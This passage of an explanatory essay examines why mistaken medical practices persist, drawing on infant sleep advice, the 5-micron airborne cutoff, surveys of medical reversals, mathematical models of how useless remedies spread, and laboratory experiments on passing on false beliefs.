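| Use the back | 9.75 | 2.0 | 4.9 times |

The real studies followed the same pattern, with a pooled odds ratio of 2.95 in those done before the advice changed and 6.91 in those done afterwards. Parents' reports may account for part of the difference, since a bereaved parent might be reluctant to report a position by then considered dangerous.

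A study in Avon, in the west of England, reported its results in July 1990, and the British government launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. SIDS fell by 50 to 70% in many countries as parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues regard this fall as the best evidence that front sleeping was dangerous. They estimate that 11,000 more babies died in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991 than would have died at the rate of the year after the campaign, or nearly twelve a week. They put the toll in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more. They call the figure for England and Wales crude. It attributes the whole fall to sleeping position, although the campaign also warned parents about smoking and overheating. Even a prompt review could not have saved all of these babies, since some would have died while researchers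 were confirming the result.

The new advice spread unevenly. Finland formally revised its guidelines only in 2000, and according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*, Finnish maternity clinics went on recommending the side position for some years. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fifth of mothers in the United States still do not put their babies on their backs to sleep in the first six months.

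### The 5-micron line

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, official guidance classed exhaled particles larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets, which supposedly fell to the ground within a metre or two. It classed smaller ones as aerosols, which float. On this basis, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced in March 2020 that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", and recommended close-fitting respirators for health workers only during certain procedures.

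Physics gives no reason to draw a line at 5 microns. In still air, a small drop of diameter *d* falls at a speed of *ρgd*²/18*η*, where *ρ* is its density, *g* is gravity and *η* is the viscosity of the air. A drop ten times as wide therefore falls a hundred times as fast. William Wells, an American engineer who studied tuberculosis with his wife Mildred, published falling times in 1934. The times for 1 and 10 microns below are his, and the other two are calculated from the formula.

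| Diameter | Time to fall 2 metres in still air |
|---|---|
| 1 micron | 16 hours |
| 5 microns | 40 minutes |
| 10 microns | 10 minutes |
| 100 microns | 6 seconds |

Wells himself put the boundary at about 100 microns. Larger drops reach the floor before they dry, while smaller ones dry in the air and leave a speck that can drift around a room. According to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, later work puts the boundary between 60 and 100 microns, so a particle of that size has more than a thousand times the mass of one at 5 microns.

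Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced the 5-micron figure back through the citations in official guidelines. Many guidelines gave no source, and those that did often led to Wells, whose 1934 papers do not mention 5 microns. The number came from research in the 1930s and 1940s on workplace dust, which suggested that only particles of about 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest parts of the lungs. This mattered for tuberculosis, which guideline writers treated as the model of an airborne disease. In 1964 Alexander Langmuir, who directed epidemiology at the agency that became the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used 5 microns to separate droplets from aerosols, and gave as his reason how far particles reach into the lungs. Later writers kept the number but used it to mark which particles stay in the air. Randall and colleagues found no text that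 made this switch openly, so this last step is an inference, though a likely one.

Epidemiologists were reluctant to check the figure because the rejection of miasma theory had made airborne infection sound like a superstition. Charles Chapin, the influential health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued in a 1910 textbook that diseases spread by contact and that worrying about the air would distract people from preventing that kind of spread. In the 1930s the Wellses complained that critics dismissed their work as a revival of "the ancient and exploded theory of miasmas".

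Chapin's side correctly observed that people mostly catch respiratory infections from someone close by, and took this as evidence for droplets. But the fine particles in a person's breath are also most concentrated near the mouth, so closeness could not show which route was responsible. Similarly, the height of the ground in Farr's London could not show whether cholera spread through water or air.

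Better experiments had already been done in the 1890s, when Carl Flügge's team in Breslau had volunteers rinse their mouths with harmless bacteria and then talk, cough or sneeze in a room full of culture plates. Colonies grew as far as 2 metres from the talkers, 4 metres from the coughers and 9 metres from the sneezers. The team left the plates out for up to five hours so that fine particles could settle. Later writers remembered Flügge only for large droplets that fall nearby, and even the Wellses misread him. In about 1960 Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills published an experiment in which guinea pigs caught tuberculosis from the air of a hospital ward. That convinced most people that tuberculosis spreads through the air, but the default assumption about other diseases did not change. Langmuir conceded only in the 1980s that Wells had been right about measles.

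In July 2020, 239 scientists urged health agencies to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. WHO repeated the 5-micron cutoff between droplets and aerosols in a scientific brief that month, and CDC began to use the word "airborne" in October. Nobody can say how many infections the delay caused. Infections among health workers in Wuhan dropped sharply after hospitals adopted full airborne precautions, but much else was changing at the same time.

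WHO has since stopped using the size cutoff. Its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024), which CDC and three other public health agencies supported, records experts' agreement that particles come in a continuous range of sizes and that "no single cut off points should be applied". The report instead distinguishes between inhaling particles, at short or long range, and having them land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. But WHO described the agreement as a first phase, with more research to come before any change in its advice on preventing infection.

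American hospitals still rely on a CDC guideline from 2007. An advisory committee drafted a replacement that dropped the old division. CDC praised the change but sent the draft back for further discussion with a wider range of experts. The government then abolished the committee on 31 March 2025, according to HealthDay's *Trump Administration Ends CDC's Key Infection Control Committee* (2025). Infection Control Today's *The Disbanding of HICPAC* describes the revision as almost finished by then. In December 2025, SHEA and another professional society announced a substitute advisory group (SHEA, 2025). As of mid-2026, the latest entry in CDC's list of changes to the 2007 guideline was from September 2024 and concerned precautions for a few specific viruses.

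### How often trials overturn established practice

These four cases are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how common such errors are. Some researchers have tried to count them, defining a medical reversal as a trial that finds an established practice no better than doing less, or than what doctors did before.

Vinay Prasad and colleagues, in *A decade of reversal* (2013), read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles on a medical practice, 981 examined a new practice and 363 tested something doctors already did. In that second group, 146 articles (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

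Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and to later years of the *New England Journal*. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices, and in 1,229 an established practice did well or the result was unclear. The remaining 415 were possible reversals. They checked these against systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, and removed 19 that a review contradicted. Of the 396 left, reviews supported the reversal in 209 and were inconclusive in 109, and 78 had no review. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals.

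| Survey | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The first row does not show that 40% of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt. They don't run trials of plainly useful treatments such as setting a broken leg. Editors of leading journals may also prefer surprising results. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that reversals were infrequent in the specialty's official guidelines, partly because hardly anyone had tested the recommendations properly. The true share of useless practices could therefore be lower or higher than these surveys suggest.

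The definition is also generous. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside trials, even if it was not widespread, and counted a failure to show a benefit as a reversal. Some of their cases are solid. Among about 2,500 stroke patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length compression stockings developed deep-vein clots, against 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused more side effects. Others are doubtful, such as breast screening for women in their forties. In the trial they relied on, screened women had a relative risk of dying from breast cancer of 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04. This is compatible with no effect, but also with a one-third reduction in risk.

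Far more practices have never been decisively tested. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, cite an assessment of systematic reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of the treatments. They also describe the response to a large 2007 trial on stable angina, chest pain that comes on with exertion. The trial found that opening the narrowed artery, usually with a metal tube called a stent, was no better than drugs as a routine first step. American doctors performed 13% fewer of these procedures in the month after publication, but by 2010 the number had returned to its pre-trial level.

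## Mathematical models of how useless treatments spread

People in the historical cases had particular reasons for keeping a mistaken practice, such as a revered teacher, a persuasive theory or a confusing name. Researchers who study cultural evolution have asked whether a useless remedy could spread without any of these, among people who simply copy one another and give up what fails them. A mathematical model can show whether a mechanism could do this under stated assumptions, but not whether it did so in Broussais's Paris, so the assumptions matter as much as the results.

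### Longer illness, more converts

Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, start with one sick person who tries a new remedy. Other sick people see him using it, and some of them take it up. They do not judge whether it is working for him. Each user does judge it for himself, and the more slowly a remedy lets people recover, the sooner they abandon it. In the simplest case a user stops winning converts when he dies, gives up the remedy or gets well. The average number of people he converts is then

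*w* = *a*₁ / (*m* + *n* + *h* + *t* + *s*)

Here *a*₁ is the number of converts a sick user makes per year. The other letters are yearly rates: *m* is the death rate from other causes, *n* the extra death rate from the disease, *s* the rate of natural recovery, *t* the amount the remedy adds to that rate, and *h* the rate at which users abandon the remedy. A useless remedy has *t* = 0, and a harmful one has a negative *t*. Adding the five rates gives the speed at which a person's time as a sick user comes to an end, so dividing by the sum gives more converts to those who stay ill and keep faith. The abandonment rate is

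*h* = *r* exp(−*a*(*s* + *t*))

where *r* is the rate for a remedy that prevents recovery altogether, and *a* determines how steeply abandonment falls as recovery gets faster.

In their main example, *a*₁ = 12, *m* = 0.016, *n* = 0.008, *r* = 40.17 and *a* = 0.5. The natural recovery rate is *s* = 6, so an untreated illness lasts two months on average. For a useless remedy, *h* is 40.17 × *e*⁻³, or 2.00, and *w* is 12 / 8.024, or 1.50. A cure that doubles the recovery rate has *t* = 6. Hardly anyone abandons it (*h* = 0.10), but its users recover within about a month, so *w* is only 12 / 12.12, or 0.99. A harmful remedy that halves the recovery rate (*t* = −3) keeps people ill for longer, but so many abandon it that *w* is 1.00.

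A remedy eventually dies out if each user converts fewer than one other person on average. The cure is just below this threshold and the useless remedy is above it. Chance still matters early on, and by the same formula a useless remedy with a single inventor would disappear about two times in three.

Tanaka and colleagues chose the value of *r* that makes a useless remedy the best spreader, so their example shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. More generally, the sum of the five rates is smallest when *s* + *t* = ln(*ar*)/*a*, which here equals 6. The remedy that spreads best is therefore the one whose users recover in about two months, however long the illness would have lasted without it. This remedy shortens an illness that normally lasts six months to two, but doubles the length of one that normally clears up in a month. Halving *r*, which makes users more persistent,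 raises the favoured recovery time to about 2.6 months.

Useless and harmful remedies are thus most likely to spread when they are used for illnesses that most people soon get over. The relapsing fever for which Edinburgh doctors bled almost every patient was one such illness.

### When recovered patients keep talking

The result changes if people go on recommending a remedy after they recover. Writing *L* for the sum *m* + *n* + *h* + *t* + *s*, the number of converts becomes

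*w* = *a*₁/*L* + ((*s* + *t*)/*L*) × *a*₂/(*m* + *h*)

where *a*₂ is the number of converts a recovered user makes per year. The fraction (*s* + *t*)/*L* is the chance that someone recovers while still using the remedy, and 1/(*m* + *h*) is the average number of years for which he then goes on recommending it. Tanaka and colleagues set *a*₂ at 1.2, a tenth of the rate for sick users. The useless remedy now makes 1.9 converts per user and the cure 11.3.

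The last column of the table covers illnesses that come back. In this version of the model, only sick people convert others to the treatment, but users who recover fall ill again after six months on average.

| Remedy | Only sick users recommend it | Recovered users recommend it too | Illness keeps returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the recovery rate | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Useless | 1.50 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
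| Doubles the recovery rate | 0.99 | 11.3 | 15.4 |

When an illness recurs, loyal users of the cure win converts each time they fall sick. But if the cure also prevents relapses, its users show it to others less often, and it spreads less easily. Tanaka and colleagues therefore expect useless remedies mainly where people use them only when ill and rarely get the illness twice.

Recovered users need to talk very little to produce the reversal in the second column. By the formula, the cure matches the useless remedy once a recovered user makes 0.06 converts a year, or one every sixteen years. The surprising result in the first column therefore holds only if recovered users say almost nothing about their treatment, which is seldom the case.

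However, the size of the reversal depends on a doubtful assumption about how quickly people abandon each remedy. In the model, recovered users of the useless remedy give it up at a rate of 2.00 a year, twenty times the rate for the cure, as if they knew it was useless, although all of them got well while taking it. Someone who had recovered after being bled had no obvious reason to lose faith in bleeding. If recovered users abandoned both remedies at the cure's rate, the useless remedy would make 9.3 converts and the cure 11.3. Recommendations from recovered patients strongly favour a real cure only if something has already led users of the useless remedy to doubt it.

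Tanaka and colleagues also defend the assumption that people copy treatments without judging the results. To judge a remedy, they point out, an observer would have to know whether the other person had the same illness, whether the remedy would work equally well for the observer, and whether the other person would have recovered anyway. A way of finding food is easier to judge because anyone can see the size of the harvest. They add that if people reliably copied whatever worked, only good remedies would spread, but history is full of bad ones. For thousands of years, horse owners have treated lameness by "firing", or burning the leg with a hot iron, and many still do, although trials found no benefit.

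Tanaka and colleagues concede that sick people can also ask others about their experiences, which might cancel the advantage a useless treatment gains from a long illness. But they think people trust their own results more than other people's reports. They also doubt that prestige explains useless remedies, since the medical profession now campaigns against many of them. That argument works for healing crystals but not for bloodletting, which the most prestigious doctors recommended for two thousand years.

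### Credit for the last remedy tried

Hong (2023), in *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies*, models people who know of two remedies. A patient tries one and switches to the other if he has not recovered after a certain time. He credits his recovery to whichever he took last. Newcomers ask earlier patients which remedy works, and their chance of trying a remedy first is proportional to the number of patients who credit it.

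Let *F*₁ be the chance that a patient who starts with the better remedy recovers before his patience runs out, and *F*₂ the same chance for the worse remedy. Suppose a share *p* of patients start with the better one. It gets the credit from those who start with it and recover in time, and from those who start with the worse remedy and switch. The share who credit it is therefore

*pF*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*₂)

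This is also the share of the next generation who will try it first. The share stops changing when it equals *p*, which happens at

*p** = (1 − *F*₂) / (2 − *F*₁ − *F*₂)

Suppose recovery takes 5 days on average with the better remedy and 10 with the worse, and that both times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 days. If patients wait 8 days, *F*₁ is 0.933 and *F*₂ is 0.159, so *p** is 0.841 / 0.908, or 93%. If they wait only 5 days, *F*₁ falls to 0.5 and *F*₂ to 0.006, and the share crediting the better remedy falls to 67%.

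Hong also models newcomers who copy what patients did instead of asking what they believe. Anyone who switched has used both remedies, so his behaviour counts in favour of both. The last column shows the results of Hong's formula for this case, without any added tendency to copy the majority.

| Days patients wait | Try the better remedy first, if newcomers ask what worked | Try the better remedy first, if newcomers copy what people did |
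|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93% | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% |
| 2 | 52% | 51% |

When patients wait 8 days, about 84% of those who credit the worse remedy had taken the better one first and lost patience with it. The worse remedy's popularity also limits its own growth. If everybody started with the better remedy, nearly 7% would still switch to the worse one and credit it.

The patients in this model report accurately what happened to them, and no one defers to authority. Their reports still mislead, because a recovery soon after a treatment looks like its effect. A physician whom families called only after household remedies had failed would likewise have received credit for recoveries that soon followed treatment.

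During fieldwork among the Nuosu of southwest China, Hong met people who had gone to hospital, seen no improvement and then held a healing ritual. They talked about the ritual's success and mentioned the hospital only when he asked. This fits the model, although it doesn't show which treatment, if either, helped them.

A better remedy can still drive out a worse one if people are patient and hear from few others. In one of Hong's simulations, newcomers each asked three people about remedies and learned only of those that somebody gave credit. Patients waited 7 days for remedies that took an average of 5 and 6 days to work, with a standard deviation of 1 day. Eventually nobody had heard of the slower remedy. This is less likely when newcomers ask more people, because they need only one mention to learn of a remedy. A better remedy is also more likely to replace a worse one if it works quickly.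 Western eye surgery quickly displaced traditional treatments in southern China in the late nineteenth century, which Hong attributes to how soon patients could see the results.

The model covers only illnesses from which everyone eventually recovers, so it suits colds and mild fevers better than pneumonia. Hong also assumes that everyone is equally patient and credits a remedy based on timing alone. A patient with a theory might instead credit the remedy he believed in all along.

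### Strong expectations

*The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) models people who have expectations about a technique before they have any evidence. Hong and Henrich designed the model to explain belief in divination, the attempt to discover hidden facts by supernatural means, but it applies to any technique that sometimes seems to work. Each person keeps a count of successes, α, and a count of failures, β, and estimates the success rate as α/(α + β). The counts start with some imaginary cases, which represent the person's initial expectations, and every case the person experiences or hears about adds to one of the counts.

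If he starts with one success and one failure, and then sees 10 successes and 90 failures, his estimate is 11/102, or 11%. If he starts with 20 successes and one failure, the same 100 cases bring his estimate to 30/121, or 25%. The evidence lowers his estimate in both cases, but the result still depends on what he expected at the start.

Hong and Henrich simulated many generations of such learners using a technique with a true success rate of 10%. The average estimate settled at 11% when newcomers started with one imaginary success, 22% when they started with ten, and 34% when they started with twenty. The estimates stay too high because every newcomer begins with the same expectation and sees a limited number of cases. Evidence does not accumulate from one generation to the next unless someone records it, as hospitals did when they began to publish their registers.

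The initial expectation can come from intuition or from a doctrine learned in childhood or at university. Humoral theory could have supplied one, since it gave students reasons to expect success before they had seen a patient. In this model, doctrine raises the starting estimate, and a lifetime of cases is not enough to bring it all the way down.

People also learn from what others do, and may overestimate how confident those others are. If success would be worth ten times the cost, a person will use a technique he thinks has more than a one-in-ten chance of working. An onlooker who sees him use it may conclude that he is sure it works. The effect was modest in one set of simulations, where the average estimate rose from 9% when the benefit was five times the cost to about 14% when it was ten or twenty times the cost.

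The people in the model never ask how often they would have succeeded without the technique, which seems realistic. When Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults in Sichuan how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64%. For his dissertation, *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies* (2022), Hong asked Yi villagers to judge a diviner who correctly predicts the sex of 50 out of 100 unborn babies. More than a quarter rated the diviner's ability high or very high, and fewer than 15% realised that someone guessing at random would probably do equally well.

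### Failures that go unreported

A learner with no doctrine to mislead him can still overestimate a remedy if he does not hear about its failures. Hong and Henrich add this to their model by leaving out a share θ of the failures. If the true success rate is *R* and people report every success, the rate among the reports is

*R* / (*R* + (1 − θ)(1 − *R*))

If the true success rate is 10%, the reported rate is 14% when three in ten failures go unreported and 22% when six in ten do. Hearing more reports does not correct the error. In the second case, a learner who hears a thousand reports will be more confident that the rate is 22% than one who hears fifty.

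Reporting bias is easiest to detect where the true success rate is known. About half of all guesses about the sex of an unborn baby should be correct. Hong searched Chinese dynastic histories, encyclopaedias and local gazetteers for such predictions and found many more successes than failures in all three. A reader who trusted these books would conclude that the methods worked.

In *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014), De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling measured the bias in Amazon reviews by comparing reviews of a book on the Atkins weight-loss diet with clinical trials in which participants received the book. At around six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) had lost at least 10 kg, compared with 19 of 71 participants (27%) in one of the trials. The average loss was about 25 kg in the reviews and 7 kg in the trials.

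If the whole gap is due to differences in who wrote reviews, people who had lost 10 kg were about 35 times as likely to write one as people who had not. That ratio seems too large, and some of the gap probably has other causes. For instance, people who gave up the diet after a few weeks had no six-month result to report, whereas trials usually keep weighing participants who stray from the diet. De Barra and colleagues doubt that fake reviews are responsible, because the gap stayed about the same size from 1996 to 2012.

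They found a smaller bias in reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for women trying to conceive. Among reviewers who had taken the pills for about one menstrual cycle, 100 of 190 (53%) reported a pregnancy. In a German study that followed women from the time they began trying, 129 of 340 (38%) conceived in the first cycle. By the same calculation, women who became pregnant were about 1.8 times as likely to write a review as women who did not. The true ratio was probably higher, because many reviewers had already been trying for a year and were less fertile on average than the German women.

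For a remedy with a true success rate of 10%, a ratio of 1.8 would raise the reported rate to 17%, and a ratio of 35 would raise it to 80%. The bias seems common, but its size varies too much to assume a particular figure for bloodletting. It can also affect choices. In experiments by de Barra and colleagues, people preferred a diet with typical Amazon reviews to one with reviews edited to match the trials, although they responded to the reviews' enthusiasm rather than the number of kilograms lost.

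De Barra and colleagues proved that a worse remedy can earn a better reputation even when people report on every remedy with the same bias. Suppose people always report a full recovery (10 points), report a partial recovery (5 points) half the time, and never report a failure (0 points). One remedy gives half its users a full recovery and the other half a partial one. A second remedy also gives half its users a full recovery but fails for the rest. The average report is 8.3 points for the first remedy and 10 for the second, although the second is worse. This happens because reports of partial recovery lower the first remedy's average, while the second remedy's failures go unreported.

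Death can hide failures in the same way. De Barra and colleagues suggest that bloodletting was most dangerous to patients who were already weak, and who would have stayed in poor health if they had survived. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients are this weak. If a doctor bleeds none of the 100 and they all live, he will later meet 70 healthy former patients and 30 ailing ones. If he bleeds them all and the 30 weak ones die, every former patient he meets will be healthy.

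This could mislead a doctor who relied on memory or on the people he met in the street. Some Greek physicians in the *Epidemics*, and later Louis in Paris, avoided this mistake by counting the dead, but even complete records did not give them a fair comparison.

Some remedies that fail a modern trial may also have done their users some good. In Hong's *The Population Dynamics of Placebo Effect*, belief in a treatment improves its results, which then strengthen the belief. Suppose a remedy succeeds 30% of the time for people with no faith in it, and complete faith adds 20 percentage points. If people's faith, on a scale from 0 to 1, matches the success rate *E*, then *E* = 0.3 + 0.2*E*, so the rate settles at 37.5%. Hong finds that this process mostly hinders new treatments, because people have not yet learned to believe in them. Placebo effects are clearest for self-reported pain and are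 much less likely to explain the belief that bleeding saved people from dying of pneumonia.

### When copying helps, and when it doesn't

Even without these distortions, copying at random does not necessarily make a population better off than individual learning would. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* by imagining animals called snerdwumps that live in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves which behaviour suits the environment, and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

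A correct behaviour is worth a benefit *b*. Learning alone always finds it but uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit, so an individual learner gains *b*(1 − *c*). Copying is free, but there is a chance *u* in each generation that the environment is reshuffled, after which old information is no better than a guess. If a share *q* of the population copies, a copier gains on average

*b*(1 − *q*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *q*(1 − *u*))

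Rogers drew his graph with *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8. Individual learners then always gain 0.1. The first few copiers gain 0.2, so natural selection makes copying more common. But if 90% of the population copied, a copier would gain only 0.02. The two strategies do equally well when 56% copy, and the proportion stays there. Everyone then gains 0.1, the same as before anyone copied.

The navy's lime juice fits this model better than bloodletting does, because the belief in citrus juice had once been right and went out of date. Rogers also assumes that anyone who investigates for himself finds the truth, but a physician who judged bleeding by watching his patients could easily go wrong.

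*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) extends the model with a simulated AI agent that learns from all the other agents. It draws on far more sources than an ordinary copier, but its information still has to come from individuals who have examined the environment.

The main reply to Rogers is that real people can both copy and find out for themselves. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) adds learners who copy first, check the result, and learn for themselves only if it proves unsatisfactory. These learners always do better than pure copiers. They usually do better than pure individual learners too, but may not when copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

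With Rogers's own numbers, critical learners can gain more than six times as much as individual learners. Suppose everyone is a critical learner, and checking is never wrong and doesn't reduce anyone's gain. The environment stays the same in 20% of generations, and a reshuffle leaves the old behaviour right in half of the others, so a copied behaviour is right 60% of the time. Those who copied the right behaviour gain 1, and the remaining 40% learn for themselves and gain 0.1. The average gain is 0.64.

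Selective copying is not always the best strategy. Eriksson, Miu and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, held a tournament between computer programs that decided when to learn something new and when to improve what they already knew. They found that conformity and blind copying are favoured when complex behaviours are the product of many people's improvements. Someone who inherits a technique refined over generations has little chance of inventing a better one alone.

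The advantage of critical learning also depends on whether the learner can recognise a bad result. A person who copies a fishing method and catches nothing knows that something is wrong. But in the imaginary town, 82 of the healer's 100 fever patients recovered, and would have recovered without him. If each patient had judged bleeding by whether he got better, those 82 would have concluded that it worked.

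## Laboratory experiments on how people pass on and correct false beliefs

Models of how useless treatments spread depend on assumptions about how people copy one another and judge results. In a laboratory, researchers can watch people do both. They can also introduce a false belief, so they know where it came from and can see how long it lasts.

### A planted error that wore off

In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell planted a false belief using an optical illusion. In a completely dark room, a single stationary point of light seems to drift. Volunteers who judged it alone thought on average that it moved about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell seated other volunteers with planted participants, who had been told to report fifteen or sixteen inches. After each round of judgements, one person left and a new volunteer came in. The planted participants left first, so after a few rounds the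 volunteers could learn only from one another.

The first volunteers went along with the planted participants' exaggerated estimates. The exaggeration lasted for another four or five replacements after the last planted participant had left, shrinking until the groups gave much the same estimates as people judging alone. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence by itself could not sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". They thought that lasting beliefs, even superstitions, must have some value of their own.

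The light had not moved, so an estimate of four inches was wrong too. By relying on what they saw, the volunteers corrected the planted error only partly. Replacing more of them would not have brought the estimate down to zero, because each newcomer would have seen the same illusion without being taught it.

The experiment also suggests that teaching alone does not easily preserve a mistake. Suppose each generation of doctors had kept 95% of its teachers' confidence in bleeding and lost the rest through experience. After 80 generations, or about two thousand years, less than 2% of the original confidence would have remained. Bloodletting lasted that long, so either experience did not weaken doctors' confidence in it or something kept restoring that confidence. Books could have restored it, because each new class of medical students could read Galen's own words, whereas Jacobs and Campbell's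 later volunteers never met the people who had started the exaggeration.

In 1977 Lynne Zucker used the same illusion to test whether a more official setting would make the error last longer. Some volunteers judged the light alongside another person. She told others they belonged to a model organisation whose members came and went, and in a third version she also gave the established member the title of Light Operator. The false estimates passed from person to person with the least loss when they came from a Light Operator, and with the most when they came from just another participant.

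Zucker (1987) later listed two features of an institutional practice: people treat it as a rule or fact outside themselves, and it belongs to a formal structure rather than to particular individuals. A professor's lecture on fever in a medieval university had both features. Her experiment is therefore good evidence that testimony can sustain an error for longer when it comes from someone who holds an office.

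Neither experiment shows that the volunteers believed what they said. They gave their estimates aloud and their answers had no consequences, so some may have agreed out of politeness. Some might also have assumed that a Light Operator knew something about the light, which would have made it sensible to defer to him. In both experiments the researchers introduced the error, so the results cannot explain how people come to believe in a useless treatment when nobody has deliberately introduced the belief.

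### Bloodletting without Galen

Historians usually explain bloodletting by the authority of ancient physicians. Mercier (2014), in *Toward The Seamless Integration Of The Sciences*, points out that if this were right, later doctors would have adopted almost any other treatment Galen and the Hippocratic writers had taught instead. Peoples who had never heard of Galen should then seldom have practised bloodletting.

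Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, searched a large database of anthropologists' descriptions of the world's cultures. They found bloodletting used as a treatment in 60 cultures, on every inhabited continent. Neighbouring peoples may have learned it from one another, so the researchers also looked at a standard sample of 60 cultures, each from a different part of the world, and found it in 15 of them. Mercier mentions several tools used for it, including miniature bows and arrows in North America, stones in Australia and horns in parts of Africa.

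In ten of the 14 cultures with the most detailed descriptions of bloodletting, people spoke of bad blood that had to come out. In 11, the healer at least sometimes cut close to the pain, for example on the forehead for a headache. There was no sign in any of the 14 that people used bloodletting to treat illnesses they blamed on witchcraft.

Most anthropologists did their fieldwork after Europeans had arrived, so some of these peoples could have learned bloodletting from settlers or missionaries. Choosing cultures from separate regions does not rule this out, but the variety of tools, reasons and methods makes a single European source unlikely. The sample also includes 45 cultures with no record of the practice. Even if anthropologists overlooked it in some of them, people seem to come up with bloodletting often, but by no means always.

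Europe was the only continent where healers more often cut somewhere other than the painful part. This may be because Galen linked particular veins to particular organs, and bled the right hand for the liver and the left for the spleen. His teaching seems to have influenced how European doctors bled their patients, even if people would have thought of bleeding without it.

Miton and colleagues then ran three experiments with participants in the United States, most of whom did not believe that bloodletting works. One person read a short story, did something else for a while, and then wrote the story down from memory. The next person read that version and did the same. Stories about bloodletting survived longer in these chains than stories about some other common therapies. When the healer in the original story cut the patient far from the pain, people retelling it often moved the cut to the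 painful spot. They moved a cut away from the painful spot much less often.

In the third experiment, the original story contained no treatment. Mercier describes one version, in which a man from an Amazonian tribe has a headache that stops him hunting a bird he needs for a ritual. He accidentally cuts himself on a stone, and the next day his head feels better. After the story had been retold several times, some retellings had the man cutting himself on purpose and getting better because of it.

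Nobody in these chains had an authority to defer to, and the original story described an ordinary recovery. People introduced the false claim when they retold the story. An error can therefore begin without a mistaken teacher or a patient who misjudges his own recovery, although a real patient might well make the same mistake about his own headache.

The participants were only remembering a story, however, and Mercier says they need not have believed it. Readers expect the details of a story to matter, so some participants may have tidied up the plot by connecting the unrelated cut to the headache. Many Americans also know that doctors once bled their patients, which could have suggested the new ending. The change was complete in only some of the chains. Participants also risked nothing by repeating a story about bloodletting, unlike a patient who has to let somebody cut him.

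*Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports a larger study in which retelling also produced new claims. It had 368 complete chains of four generations. The original texts described an island where some activity was dangerous for one kind of creature, such as eating purple berries that were poisonous to it. These texts gave only facts about danger, but new norms emerged as people passed them on.

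Miton and colleagues conclude that neither medical benefit nor the prestige of Western physicians can fully explain the success of bloodletting. The cross-cultural record supports this, and is also evidence against the idea that the practice began with Galen's testimony. But authority may still explain much, including why European universities taught bleeding for centuries and why doctors took so much blood.

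### Why a useless medicine seems to work

Unlike the man with the headache, who had only one recovery to explain, a doctor sees many patients and could in principle compare those he treats with those he doesn't. Psychologists have used an imaginary illness, Lindsay syndrome, and an imaginary medicine, Batatrim, to test whether people make this comparison.

*Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* describes a typical experiment. Sixty-four psychology students at the University of Deusto in Spain acted as doctors. They saw the records of 40 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each patient a medicine, and then learned whether that patient had recovered. At the end they judged how well the medicine worked. In such experiments the medicine often does nothing, so patients recover at the same rate with or without it.

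Suppose that 80% of patients recover whatever happens, and that a student gives the medicine to 30 of the 40. On average he will see this:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the medicine | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Not given the medicine | 8 | 2 | 80% |

*When Success Is Not Enough* gives the standard measure of how far a treatment and recovery go together:

Δ*p* = *P*(recovery | treatment) − *P*(recovery | no treatment)

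Here Δ*p* is 24/30 − 8/10, or zero. But the student has seen 24 people take the medicine and get well, and only eight get well without it. He can go wrong even if he pays attention to all four cells. Suppose he counts the patients who fit the idea that the medicine works: the 24 who took it and recovered, and the two who didn't take it and stayed ill. They make up 26 of the 40 patients, which looks like fair support for the idea even though the medicine has no effect.

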